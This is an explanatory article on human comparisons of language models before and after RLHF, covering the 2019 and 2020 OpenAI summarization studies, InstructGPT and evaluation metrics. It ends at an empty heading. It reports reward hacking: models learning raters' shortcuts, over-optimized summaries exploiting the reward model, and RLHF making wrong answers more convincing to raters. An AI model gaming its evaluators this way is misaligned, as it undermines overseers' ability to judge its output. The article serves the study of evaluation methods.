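# What human comparisons of language models before and after RLHF have found

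## What a before-and-after comparison measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people approve of. Raters judge samples of the model's writing, and a second model learns to predict those judgments. Developers then train the language model to produce writing that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT in 2022, and it is still one stage in training leading chat models.

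Since 2019, researchers have tested the effects of RLHF by showing people model outputs from before and after it and asking which is better, or whether each is correct. How much such a test can establish depends on which "before" model the researchers chose, what they asked the raters, and whether they had an independent source of correct answers.

### The training stages

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A base model continues whatever text it is given, including a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models continue the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the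 Allen Institute for AI put through RLHF and other later training, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops. Both outputs contain the right name, but almost everyone would readily prefer the second.

The classic recipe for the later stages comes from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained to follow written instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers, to supply the human data. The labelers wrote example answers, and the researchers trained the base model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the SFT model, which answers a question where the base model would continue the text.

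Next comes the reward model. On a set of some 33,000 prompts, the labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each. Every pair within a ranking counts as a comparison, so nine outputs give 36 of them. The reward model takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number, and its training fits those numbers to the labelers' choices by this rule:

probability that a labeler prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

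If A and B have equal scores, the labeler is equally likely to prefer either. If A scores one point higher, the labeler has a 73% chance of preferring it, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. The rule does not depend on whether A or B is true. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer in such data is often only better than the alternatives, and all of them may be wrong.

In the reinforcement learning stage the SFT model writes answers to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, here proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person judges these answers. The algorithm maximizes, on average,

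reward-model score − β × drift from the starting model

Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Researchers estimate it by sampling answers from the new model, subtracting the starting model's log-probability for each answer from the new model's, and averaging the differences. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the new model comes to favour text that the starting model would almost never have produced. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

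The penalty is used because the reward model has learned from a limited range of outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as keeping the language model away from outputs where the reward model is unreliable. *Back to Basics* (2024) reports that the model's writing loses coherence without it. Lambert's signs of over-optimization include repeated text, switching between languages, and readable mathematical reasoning with extremely wrong answers.

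A drift penalty does much less to correct for mistakes that the reward model has learned from people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, how a rater judges it, and how the reward model imitates that judgment, which is what training optimizes. If raters tend to approve confident answers, the reward model will probably learn to do so too, and a language model can become more confident without moving far from the original model.

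### The choice of comparator

A study also needs a "before" model to compare with the trained one. The three usual choices are the base model, the base model with a helpful prompt, and the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues used all three.

An RLHF model compared with a plain base model has the benefit of every later training stage at once. The example of the president suggests how large that benefit can be even when both models have learned the same fact. If the RLHF model wins, that is good evidence that the later stages together make a model more usable, but weak evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

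Researchers can make the comparison fairer by putting a few sample exchanges before the instruction, so that the base model continues the text as an assistant would. If raters still prefer the RLHF model, their preference is harder to attribute to format alone. How much harder depends on the quality of the prompt, since a poor one leaves the base model with much of its original disadvantage.

The SFT model is the closest comparator for questions about RLHF itself, because reinforcement learning starts from it. But this comparison only measures RLHF against no further training. A developer deciding how to spend a budget might want to know how RLHF compares with spending the same money on more example answers, which takes a different experiment.

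Newer training methods make these distinctions less clear. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Lambert describes leading models in 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, which can include reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. A comparison between a published base model and the chat model built on it therefore measures the combined effect of all this training, including RLHF.

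### Preferences, ratings and right answers

The win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which raters prefer one model's output to another's. A rate of 50 per cent means that raters preferred each model equally often. A model's win rate depends on which model it is compared with. Ouyang and colleagues compared each of their models with the same 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which they chose because its performance was near the middle of the group.

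A win rate measures how often raters prefer a model's outputs, but not by how much, so a model that is slightly better every time would score 100%. Partly for this reason, studies also collect ratings of single outputs. InstructGPT's labelers, for example, rated overall quality on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings give more information about the size of a difference, but one rater may give a 5 to an output that another would give a 6.

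The approval rate, unlike either of these measures, comes from asking raters directly whether an output is right. It is the share of outputs that they judge correct or acceptable. In Wen and colleagues' study, for example, raters gave their confidence in an output in steps of 25 percentage points, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

Correctness is the share of outputs that are right, and it must be measured independently of the raters' verdicts, using a source such as an answer key, a full suite of tests for a computer program, or a panel of experts without a time limit. Such checking takes a lot of work, so the raters in these experiments often work under a time limit. Wen and colleagues, for example, allowed 3 minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and 10 minutes to judge a computer program.

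With approval and correctness both in hand, a researcher can count the raters' mistakes:

- The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve.
- The false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that raters reject.

A false-positive rate of 40% means that evaluators judged 40% of a model's wrong outputs to be correct, which is few cases if the model is nearly always right. Wen and colleagues calculate the rate only over questions that both the earlier and the later model got wrong. This holds the questions constant between the two models, but it gives a different number from the rate over all of a model's wrong outputs.

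### Blinding, and what it leaves in view

In a blinded comparison, nobody tells the raters which model wrote which output. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of medical trials with yes-or-no outcomes, which found that assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated odds ratios by 36% on average compared with assessors who did not. A rater who knows that one answer comes from the new and supposedly better model could easily exaggerate its advantage in the same way.

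Monaghan and colleagues treat blinding as a matter of degree. Patients in a drug trial may guess their group from side effects, even when the treatments look identical. Similarly, a rater who has read hundreds of language model outputs may learn to recognize the trained model by its opening phrases, its bulleted lists or the length of its responses. A comparison is only partially blinded if such cues or outside knowledge may reveal which model produced an output.

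In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to tell which model had written a text. Their classifier separated the outputs of Qwen2.5-7B's base version from those of its instruction-trained version with 96.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so the outputs do contain cues to which version wrote them. Controlling for style lowered accuracy only slightly. Across four instruction-trained models from different developers, accuracy was 96.3% on ordinary outputs, 93.0% when the prompt asked for one short paragraph, and 91.4% when it asked for plain text without formatting. These classifiers learned from 10,000 examples per model, and people would presumably do worse.

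Hiding the models' names removes the expectations raters attach to them, but raters can still prefer an answer for its layout, tone or length. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and holds that style helps convey information. On that view, a rater who picks the clearer of two answers has made no mistake. However, that choice should not be treated as evidence of accuracy.

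### How approval can rise while correctness stands still

For yes-or-no judgments, a simple identity connects the measures:

approval rate = correctness × (share of right outputs approved) + (1 − correctness) × false-positive rate

The formula for the approval rate adds the share of outputs that are right and approved to the share that are wrong and approved. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive it from the law of total probability in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The paper is about AI models that grade other models, but the arithmetic is the same when the judge is a person. In their extreme case, the judge approves everything, so the approval rate is 100% whatever the true accuracy.

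Approval can rise even when a model gets no more answers right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right, and raters approve 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 35 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so the approval rate is 55%. After training, the model still gets 50 right and raters still approve 35 of those, but they now approve 60% of the wrong ones, or 30, which raises the approval rate to 65%. Raters misjudged 35 of the 100 answers before training and misjudge 45 after it.

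The same rise from 55% to 65% could have come about in happier ways:

| | Correctness | Right outputs approved | False-positive rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| After: wrong answers look more convincing | 50% | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| After: right answers are easier to recognize | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| After: more answers are right | 83% | 70% | 40% | 65% |

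Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell these outcomes apart. Approval can rise while the model gets worse. If correctness fell to 40% and the false-positive rate rose to 60%, approval would reach 64%.

When the raters' error rates are known, the identity can also be solved for correctness, which equals the approval rate minus the false-positive rate, divided by the share of right outputs approved minus the false-positive rate. But the error rates have to be those for the model being evaluated. If a researcher measured them carefully on the "before" model in the example and assumed that they still held afterwards, the calculation would be (65 − 40) / (70 − 40), and the researcher would conclude that correctness had risen from 50% to 83% when it had not changed.

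Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, finds that this hazard occurs with real data when the judge is an AI. On one set of biology questions, an AI judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong differed sharply between the two models it was grading. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could then produce a confident but wrong estimate of which model was more accurate. RLHF might well create the same conditions for human raters, since it changes the features people use to judge an answer.

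Win rates have the same ambiguity and provide less information to resolve it. A rater may choose an answer because it is right and the other is wrong, because it is wrong but more plausible, or because both are right and it reads better. Each counts as one win. Without an independent answer key, researchers cannot tell from a preference result whether the model became more accurate, its right answers became easier to recognize, or its wrong answers became harder to catch. To separate these possibilities, they need to check both models' outputs against a key and count the raters' errors on each.

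## The first comparisons, in text continuation and summarization (2019–2020)

Two OpenAI studies, a year apart, set the pattern for later comparisons. In the first, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started with GPT-2, a base model with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and used RLHF to train it separately for four tasks. Two tasks were to continue a passage from a book, one happily and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and to summarize news articles. Raters from the data-labeling company Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

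### Continuing a passage

The continuation tasks needed little human data. The researchers trained the models on 5,000 choices by raters, then tested them on 1,024 new excerpts, taking the majority verdict of three raters on each. The RLHF model beat the untuned model 88% of the time on the happiness task and 86% on the description task. Training on 20,000 choices made almost no difference.

The untuned model was easy to beat because nothing in its input indicated that the continuation should be happy. The researchers also trained a stronger baseline by reinforcement learning against an automatic sentiment classifier built from Amazon product reviews. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices to this baseline in 77% of cases, so those choices evidently carried information about happiness in fiction that the product reviews lacked. A task like this has no right answer, so satisfying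 the raters' preferences is nearly the whole goal.

### Summaries made of copied sentences

Summarization differs from text continuation because a summary can be false. Ziegler and colleagues trained each of their main summarizers on 60,000 human choices and compared the results with four alternatives, including the source's first three sentences.

| RLHF summarizer compared with | Win rate, Reddit posts | Win rate, news articles |
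|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96% | 91% |
| SFT model | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

The last two rows worried the researchers. A GPT-2 model had apparently beaten human writers by a wide margin but lost to a rule that uses no model. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since on Reddit posts the model trained on 60,000 choices also lost 60–40 to one trained on 30,000, but noise on that scale cannot explain a 96% win rate.

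The researchers found that the model summarized mostly by copying whole sentences from the source. The copying rates below are calculated from the share of summary sentences that do not appear in the source, as given in OpenAI's post on the same work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The researchers also checked 30 summaries per model and dataset themselves, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it.

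| Model | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| SFT | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| RLHF from the base model | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| RLHF from the SFT model | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The news summarizer copied selectively. It opened with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the article began with an uninformative label. Copying also made its summaries more accurate than those of the SFT model, which paraphrased and often swapped names or merged separate sentences into false statements.

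The summarizer that raters preferred to the SFT model 97% of the time was trained with RLHF directly from the base model, so that result compares two ways of training GPT-2 rather than measuring what RLHF adds to an SFT model. The fourth row of the second table comes closer to measuring that, and it shows almost no change in accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues don't report a direct comparison between the SFT model and its RLHF version, but raters compared both with the copied opening sentences. On Reddit posts, the SFT model won 3% of those comparisons and the RLHF version won 25%. On news, they won 11% and 15%. So raters probably preferred the RLHF version, with little gain in accuracy to explain it.

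### How the raters' shortcut became the model's habit

One of two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer for the copying is that it is the easiest way to be accurate. Raters had instructions to mark down information that was not in the source, but no rule against copying. The base model occasionally copied a sentence, which made the result accurate. Raters chose those outputs, so training made copying more common.

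That would explain why raters preferred copied sentences to bad paraphrases, but not why they also preferred them to human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The researchers' second explanation is that raters wanted to work fast. A rater can recognize a copied sentence at a glance, but has to read the source to check each claim in a paraphrase. OpenAI describes the resulting rule as "if the summary copies, then select it."

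The way the team collected data made this harder to catch. Raters judged fresh outputs throughout training, with a turnaround of about 30 minutes, so some of a careless rater's choices could already have been used to train the reward model by the time quality control identified that person. Agreement rates are also consistent with raters using a shortcut. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two raters agreed 46% of the time, a rater and a researcher 38%, and two researchers 61%, so raters may have shared a standard that the researchers did not. But nobody recorded how the raters made their decisions, so the shortcut is inferred from their choices.

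The final evaluation could not have exposed the problem, because it used the same pool of raters and the same instructions as training. Ziegler and colleagues call this practice "perilous" because a model that has learned to exploit the raters' habits will do well with those raters.

### Summarization again, with more careful raters

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first set out to improve the quality of their human data. They collected it in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check its quality. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, according to OpenAI's blog post on the study, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Before seeing the post being summarized or comparing two summaries of it, raters had to write down what each summary seemed to mean. The researchers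 answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and dropped the weakest raters. They found that raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

The models were larger, in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. This time the RLHF models started from SFT models, which had learned to imitate the summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. The comparison also included base models prompted with a series of example posts and good summaries. Each model's summaries were compared with the Reddit users' own.

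The 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model won 61% of its comparisons with the reference summaries, while a 12-billion-parameter SFT model won 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model won about 70%.

Length accounts for part of this. The researchers had restricted the reference summaries to between 24 and 48 tokens, raters tended to favour longer summaries within that range, and the RLHF models came to write close to the maximum. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted each human choice from which models had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero estimates the win rate for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the larger RLHF model's win rate from 70% to 65%. At that size, length explained about a third of the gap between the RLHF and SFT models.

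This correction may be too large or too small. A longer summary can cover more of the story, so a reader may be right to prefer it. But the reward model favored longer summaries more than the raters did. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time.

Even after adjusting for length, the comparison with the 12-billion-parameter model is limited because the SFT models imitated whatever Reddit users had written, while the RLHF models benefited from thousands of hours of paid, supervised judgment. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no SFT model trained on example summaries that cost a similar amount to collect, which they say would have been too expensive.

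Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, repeated the Reddit task with openly available models and new human annotators, who also preferred RLHF models to SFT models of equal size. At about 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, they chose the RLHF model over the SFT model it was trained from more than 70% of the time.

### Accuracy and coverage

To find out what the raters liked about the summaries, Stiennon and colleagues also asked for ratings from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. Accuracy measured whether the post supported what the summary stated, and a summary with even a small unsupported detail was supposed to score no higher than 5. Coverage measured how much of the important information in the post the summary included.

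The RLHF models scored higher than the SFT models on all four measures, with the largest gain in coverage. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, 45% of the RLHF model's summaries received a perfect overall score, compared with 20% of the SFT model's and 23% of the reference summaries. Across models, overall scores correlated strongly with coverage scores.

So the summaries improved partly in accuracy, but mostly by including more of what mattered. The instructions for comparing summaries also ranked capturing the essence of a post above accuracy. In one pair that the researchers picked to illustrate the conflict between these two goals, one summary wrongly said that a bride was unsure whether to try on wedding dresses, while the other was entirely accurate but missed most of the post. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The accuracy scores are also raters'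 judgments, but they are more trustworthy here than they would be on a hard question, because the rater can check the summary against a short post on the screen.

The 2020 study also helps explain the earlier copying. On Reddit posts, the new raters gave poor marks to summaries that only copied text from the post, such as its opening sentences. In 2019, Scale AI's raters had preferred the opening sentences to the reference summaries 97% of the time. The two datasets differed in filtering and summary lengths, but a reversal that large is good evidence that the 2019 result came from how those raters worked.

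For news articles, the new raters still scored the first three sentences above the reference summaries, at 6.23 against 5.54 out of 7. Part of the difference was length, but when the researchers read the 20 most lopsided of 143 cases, they found that 13 of the references left out a key point and 10 contained information not in the article. The references were highlights from news sites, written for people who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgments were reasonable. The 2019 preference for copied text may therefore have been more reasonable for news than it had seemed.

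### Pushing the reward model too far

Stiennon and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test how far a model can be trained against a reward model before the reward model's scores stop predicting human preferences.

1. They took an earlier version of their reward model and kept it fixed.
2. They trained a range of summarizers against it, changing β, the weight of the drift penalty. In runs against this reward model, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the drift from 3.8 to 19. The most extreme model in the experiment reached about 250.
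3. For each summarizer, they worked out how often the reward model predicted that raters would prefer its summaries to the references.
4. They had raters make the same comparisons, which gave the actual win rate.

With light training, predicted and actual preference rose together. With more training, the predicted win rate kept rising while the actual one levelled off and then fell. Eventually, people tended to like summaries less the higher their predicted reward. OpenAI reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of the human-written ones. Above that level, the reward model was scoring text unlike anything in its training data.

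The over-optimized model's summaries are bizarre. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wants to take up gymnastics, its summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of quite different posts use the same misspelled words and end with the same plea for help, though they still give a rough idea of each post. The final models in the study had drifted by only 14 and 18.

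Over-optimization also happens without a learned reward model. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with learned reward models.

Raters easily rejected the gymnastics summary, but in 2019 they had repeatedly chosen the copied sentences. The over-optimized summaries scored highly because the reward model mispredicted what raters would like, whereas the high scores for copied sentences correctly reflected raters' preferences. Showing the outputs to people again will reveal the first kind of failure, but not the second unless those people judge more carefully than the ones whose choices trained the model.

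Later studies of over-optimization have often used substitutes for human evaluators. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it with a second, "gold" reward model because human judgments were too expensive to collect. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) did use human evaluators and found the same pattern. Ordinary PPO improved the model after 79 training steps and had made it much worse by step 158, while the reward-model score kept rising. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human judgments slows over-optimization, but each round brings a smaller gain.

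### What researchers believed by 2020

After the two studies, OpenAI's researchers were convinced that human feedback was a cheaper way to get good summaries than building larger models. They had shown this for one narrow task, on a dataset in which about two thirds of the posts were about relationships. They also knew that a model could learn raters' shortcuts. They blamed this on the quality of the data and thought that managing raters better would fix it.

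That remedy worked because the researchers could read a Reddit post in a minute and judge which summary was better. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that mistakes in a summary are easy to notice and do little harm, and they expected the errors of more capable systems to be subtler and more dangerous. They said the next problem to work on was tasks whose output people cannot easily evaluate.

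## InstructGPT: why labelers preferred a small trained model to a far larger one (2022)

With InstructGPT, OpenAI extended RLHF from summarization to whatever its customers asked a language model to do, such as writing rap lyrics or picking the place names out of a news article. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a base model that customers could already use over the internet, and trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Their main result is that labelers preferred the smallest model after RLHF to the largest one before it.

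OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its customers in January 2022. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), it trained the deployed models on the same human data as the models in the study, but with a slightly different method.

### Prompts, labelers and instructions

Customers wrote most of the prompts in the Playground, a web page for trying out models, while using early versions of InstructGPT that had learned only from example answers. Customers had rarely sent instructions to GPT-3, so labelers wrote the first instructions used to train those early versions. As a result, labelers wrote about 11,300 of the 12,700 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, while customers wrote 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. The test set had 3,196 prompts, all from customers who had contributed nothing to the training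 data.

The researchers found their labelers through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. They chose people who agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better, and who wrote good answers to delicate prompts. In the evaluations, a labeler rated each output, answered yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked all the outputs for that prompt, with ties allowed. To save money, the researchers usually had only one labeler judge each comparison. When two labelers judged the same comparison, they agreed 73% of the time.

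The people who judged the final models had also produced the training data, a practice Ziegler and colleagues had called perilous. During training, labelers put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about. They were still to prefer an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful if little was at stake. In borderline cases, they were to choose the output they would rather get from a customer assistant. Being more helpful was therefore not always enough to win, but it still counted for a lot. Held-out labelers, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences, which makes it less likely that the models had merely learned the habits of one team.

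### Blinding

Ouyang and colleagues do not mention blinding, but the labelers probably saw no model names. Screenshots of the rating page show outputs under neutral labels such as "Output A", and the instructions printed in the paper refer only to "several text outputs".

The labelers may still often have been able to guess which model wrote an output. They had written the example answers that the SFT models imitated, had ranked outputs from successive models for months, and could discuss cases with the researchers in a shared chat room. Comparisons with plain GPT-3 would have been the hardest to blind, because it often responded to instructions in ways that no fine-tuned model would. The study is best treated as partially blinded.

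### How much of the gain came before reinforcement learning

The main measure was each model's win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt (one that opens with sample exchanges), then the SFT models, and the RLHF models did best. The researchers also compared some models directly, and the table below gives the results for the largest InstructGPT model, with 95% confidence intervals.

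| 175B InstructGPT compared with | Win rate | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% ± 4 | 0.9 |
| SFT model | 73% ± 2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 78% ± 4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 79% ± 4 | 1.3 |

The last column shows the win rates converted to points with the formula that links reward-model scores to preferences, in which a one-point lead means winning 73% of the time. By this rough measure, InstructGPT led plain GPT-3 by 1.7 points and the SFT model by 1.0, so about 40% of its advantage over the base model was in place before reinforcement learning began. The few-shot prompt alone closed about half of the gap between plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

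Two of the researchers spent only an hour each looking for that prompt, the text that best got GPT-3 to follow instructions. They came up with four candidates and used the one that the reward model scored highest. A more thorough search might have closed more of the gap.

In the table, InstructGPT beat the SFT model and the prompted GPT-3 about equally often, even though Ouyang and colleagues rank the SFT model higher. The confidence intervals overlap, so this could be chance. Or human preferences may not fit on a single scale, in which case any division of the credit is only approximate.

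There are also reasons to be careful about attributing the whole 73% win rate over the SFT model to reinforcement learning:

- The SFT model in the comparison was not the one from which reinforcement learning started. It had gone through the example answers 16 times. The starting model had gone through them twice, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.
- The example answers were short. For prompts that labelers wrote, half of the answers had 18 tokens or fewer. A model that imitates them will probably be brief too, and labelers may have wanted more. Stiennon and colleagues had adjusted their win rates for length, but Ouyang and colleagues report no such adjustment.
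- The researchers chose the final RLHF models from several training runs by picking those with the highest human ratings, which could flatter them slightly.

The researchers also tested whether any training on instructions would have done as well (last two rows of the table). They trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, which are collections of academic language tasks, such as classifying a review as positive or negative, with an instruction attached to each. The resulting models got ratings similar to those of GPT-3 with a good prompt, and did worse than the SFT model, which had learned from about 13,000 examples. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between the academic tasks and what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

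### What GPT-3 did with an instruction

OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

GPT-3's response is a reasonable prediction, because on a web page a line like the prompt could easily belong to a list of exercises and be followed by another. The response doesn't show whether GPT-3 has information about the moon landing. But a labeler who has to pick the more helpful output will choose InstructGPT's answer without weighing any facts.

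The samples in the paper's appendix follow the same pattern. When asked for a shopping list based on a recipe, GPT-3 supplied the next step of the recipe, baking the dish for 20 to 25 minutes. InstructGPT began with the same step but then listed the ingredients. Although it made up quantities, such as eight zucchini and a pound of beef, its output was far closer to what the user had asked for.

GPT-3 did much better when the answer was also the natural continuation of the prompt. One prompt gave a news report on the death of Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, followed by three numbered questions. GPT-3 answered all three, and its only clear mistake was saying that Chief Justice John Roberts, rather than the court, had announced the death. Asked about a piece of code, GPT-3 produced multiple-choice options in the sample shown, but the researchers note that it answered the question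 about half of the time, so it had the ability but the plain prompt only sometimes elicited it.

OpenAI similarly describes the training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with a prompt. It argues that the training was too small to teach the model much. According to the paper's figures, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the largest model together took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, just under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training.

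Labelers' more detailed ratings also fit this account. Compared with GPT-3, the RLHF models more often attempted the right task and kept to explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and they less often made up information when working from a supplied text. Averaged over the three model sizes, labelers judged 81% of GPT-3's outputs suitable for a customer assistant, 88% of the SFT models' and 90% of InstructGPT's. Supervised fine-tuning therefore accounted for about three quarters of the improvement in suitability, so labelers' overall preference for InstructGPT over the SFT model must have come mostly from something other than suitability for that role.

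InstructGPT still struggled with constraints, especially when an instruction contained several. The researchers also noticed that it hedged too much. Asked what would happen to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, although it added that the pumpkin might be obliterated. They suspect that the labelers caused this, because they had been instructed to reward humility about uncertain claims. If so, the model picked up a habit from how labelers rated answers, as happened with the copied sentences in 2019.

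A test of offensive language provides the clearest sign that training had mainly taught the models to obey. The researchers gave the models the openings of sentences, some of them offensive, and used software to score how toxic the continuations were. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, and higher means more toxic.

| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
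| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3 by default, but it was better at being polite or offensive when prompted to be. Labelers found the same thing when they judged outputs from the default and polite conditions. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that they follow harmful instructions. When a prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced more questions, while InstructGPT gave detailed advice.

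### Prompts written for GPT-3

Most of these examples are instructions, which suit InstructGPT. The prompts in the main test set came from customers already using an instruction-following model, and the researchers recognized that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They therefore ran a second evaluation on prompts customers had sent to GPT-3.

Many of those prompts set up a pattern for the model to continue. One example is a heading for baby names followed by "1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." Others give the opening of a story, or list several product descriptions with their categories and leave the last category blank. A base model should do well here, because the customer wants a good continuation. The researchers left the few-shot version of GPT-3 out of this evaluation because the customers had already done the prompting themselves.

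Labelers still preferred the RLHF models. Ouyang and colleagues report that the results did not change significantly, except that the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This is the best evidence in the study that the preference was not due only to GPT-3's failure to recognize instructions. But it does not show that InstructGPT had more knowledge. Even with a list of names, a model has to infer what the customer wants, stay on the subject and stop at a sensible point, all of which the training rewarded. Some of these prompts were also plain requests, such as one to name some rare gems.

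### The claim that 1.3 billion parameters beat 175 billion

The large InstructGPT model and the large GPT-3 differ only in their later training, so the 85% win rate is easy to interpret. The claim about the small InstructGPT is more striking, because GPT-3 was more than 100 times its size, but the evidence is less direct. The supporting chart shows each model's win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, and the small InstructGPT has a higher rate than the large GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues give no head-to-head percentage for the two in the paper or its appendix.

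Comparing two models through a common opponent can mislead, because if they beat the opponent on different kinds of prompt, the one with the higher win rate could lose a direct comparison. The FLAN and T0 models allow a check on this method, since the paper reports both their win rates against the SFT model and their direct comparisons with InstructGPT. Against the SFT model, the FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons, the T0 model 26.8% and the large InstructGPT 73.4%. From those rates, the preference formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time and the T0 model 88% of the time. In direct comparisons it won 78% and 79%. The indirect method got the winner right both times, but overstated InstructGPT's win rate by about nine percentage points.

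The labelers probably did prefer the smaller model, though the size of the preference is less certain. Ouyang and colleagues report that the preference holds even when the large GPT-3 has the few-shot prompt. This rules out the simplest explanation, that GPT-3 lost only because nobody had shown it the format.

The labelers' preference does not mean that the small model was more capable in general. The researchers also tested their models on automatically scored public benchmarks. The table shows results for four of these, with no worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

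| Benchmark | GPT-3 175B | SFT 175B | RLHF 175B, no original text | InstructGPT 175B | InstructGPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 55.2 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 45.5 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 25.8 |

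The small InstructGPT scored below the large GPT-3 on all eight benchmarks of comprehension, classification and translation, and well below it on four of them. The order did not change when the prompts included worked examples. The small model scored better on summarization, measured by word overlap with reference summaries, and on some automatic measures of truthfulness and toxicity. Labelers still preferred the small model's outputs because it did what the customer had asked. That preference is sensible for someone who wants a short story or a list of ideas.

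Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on this kind of training was a better investment at the time than building larger models, at least for their customers' requests. Customers who mostly wanted translation or arithmetic might have concluded otherwise.

### Losses on benchmarks

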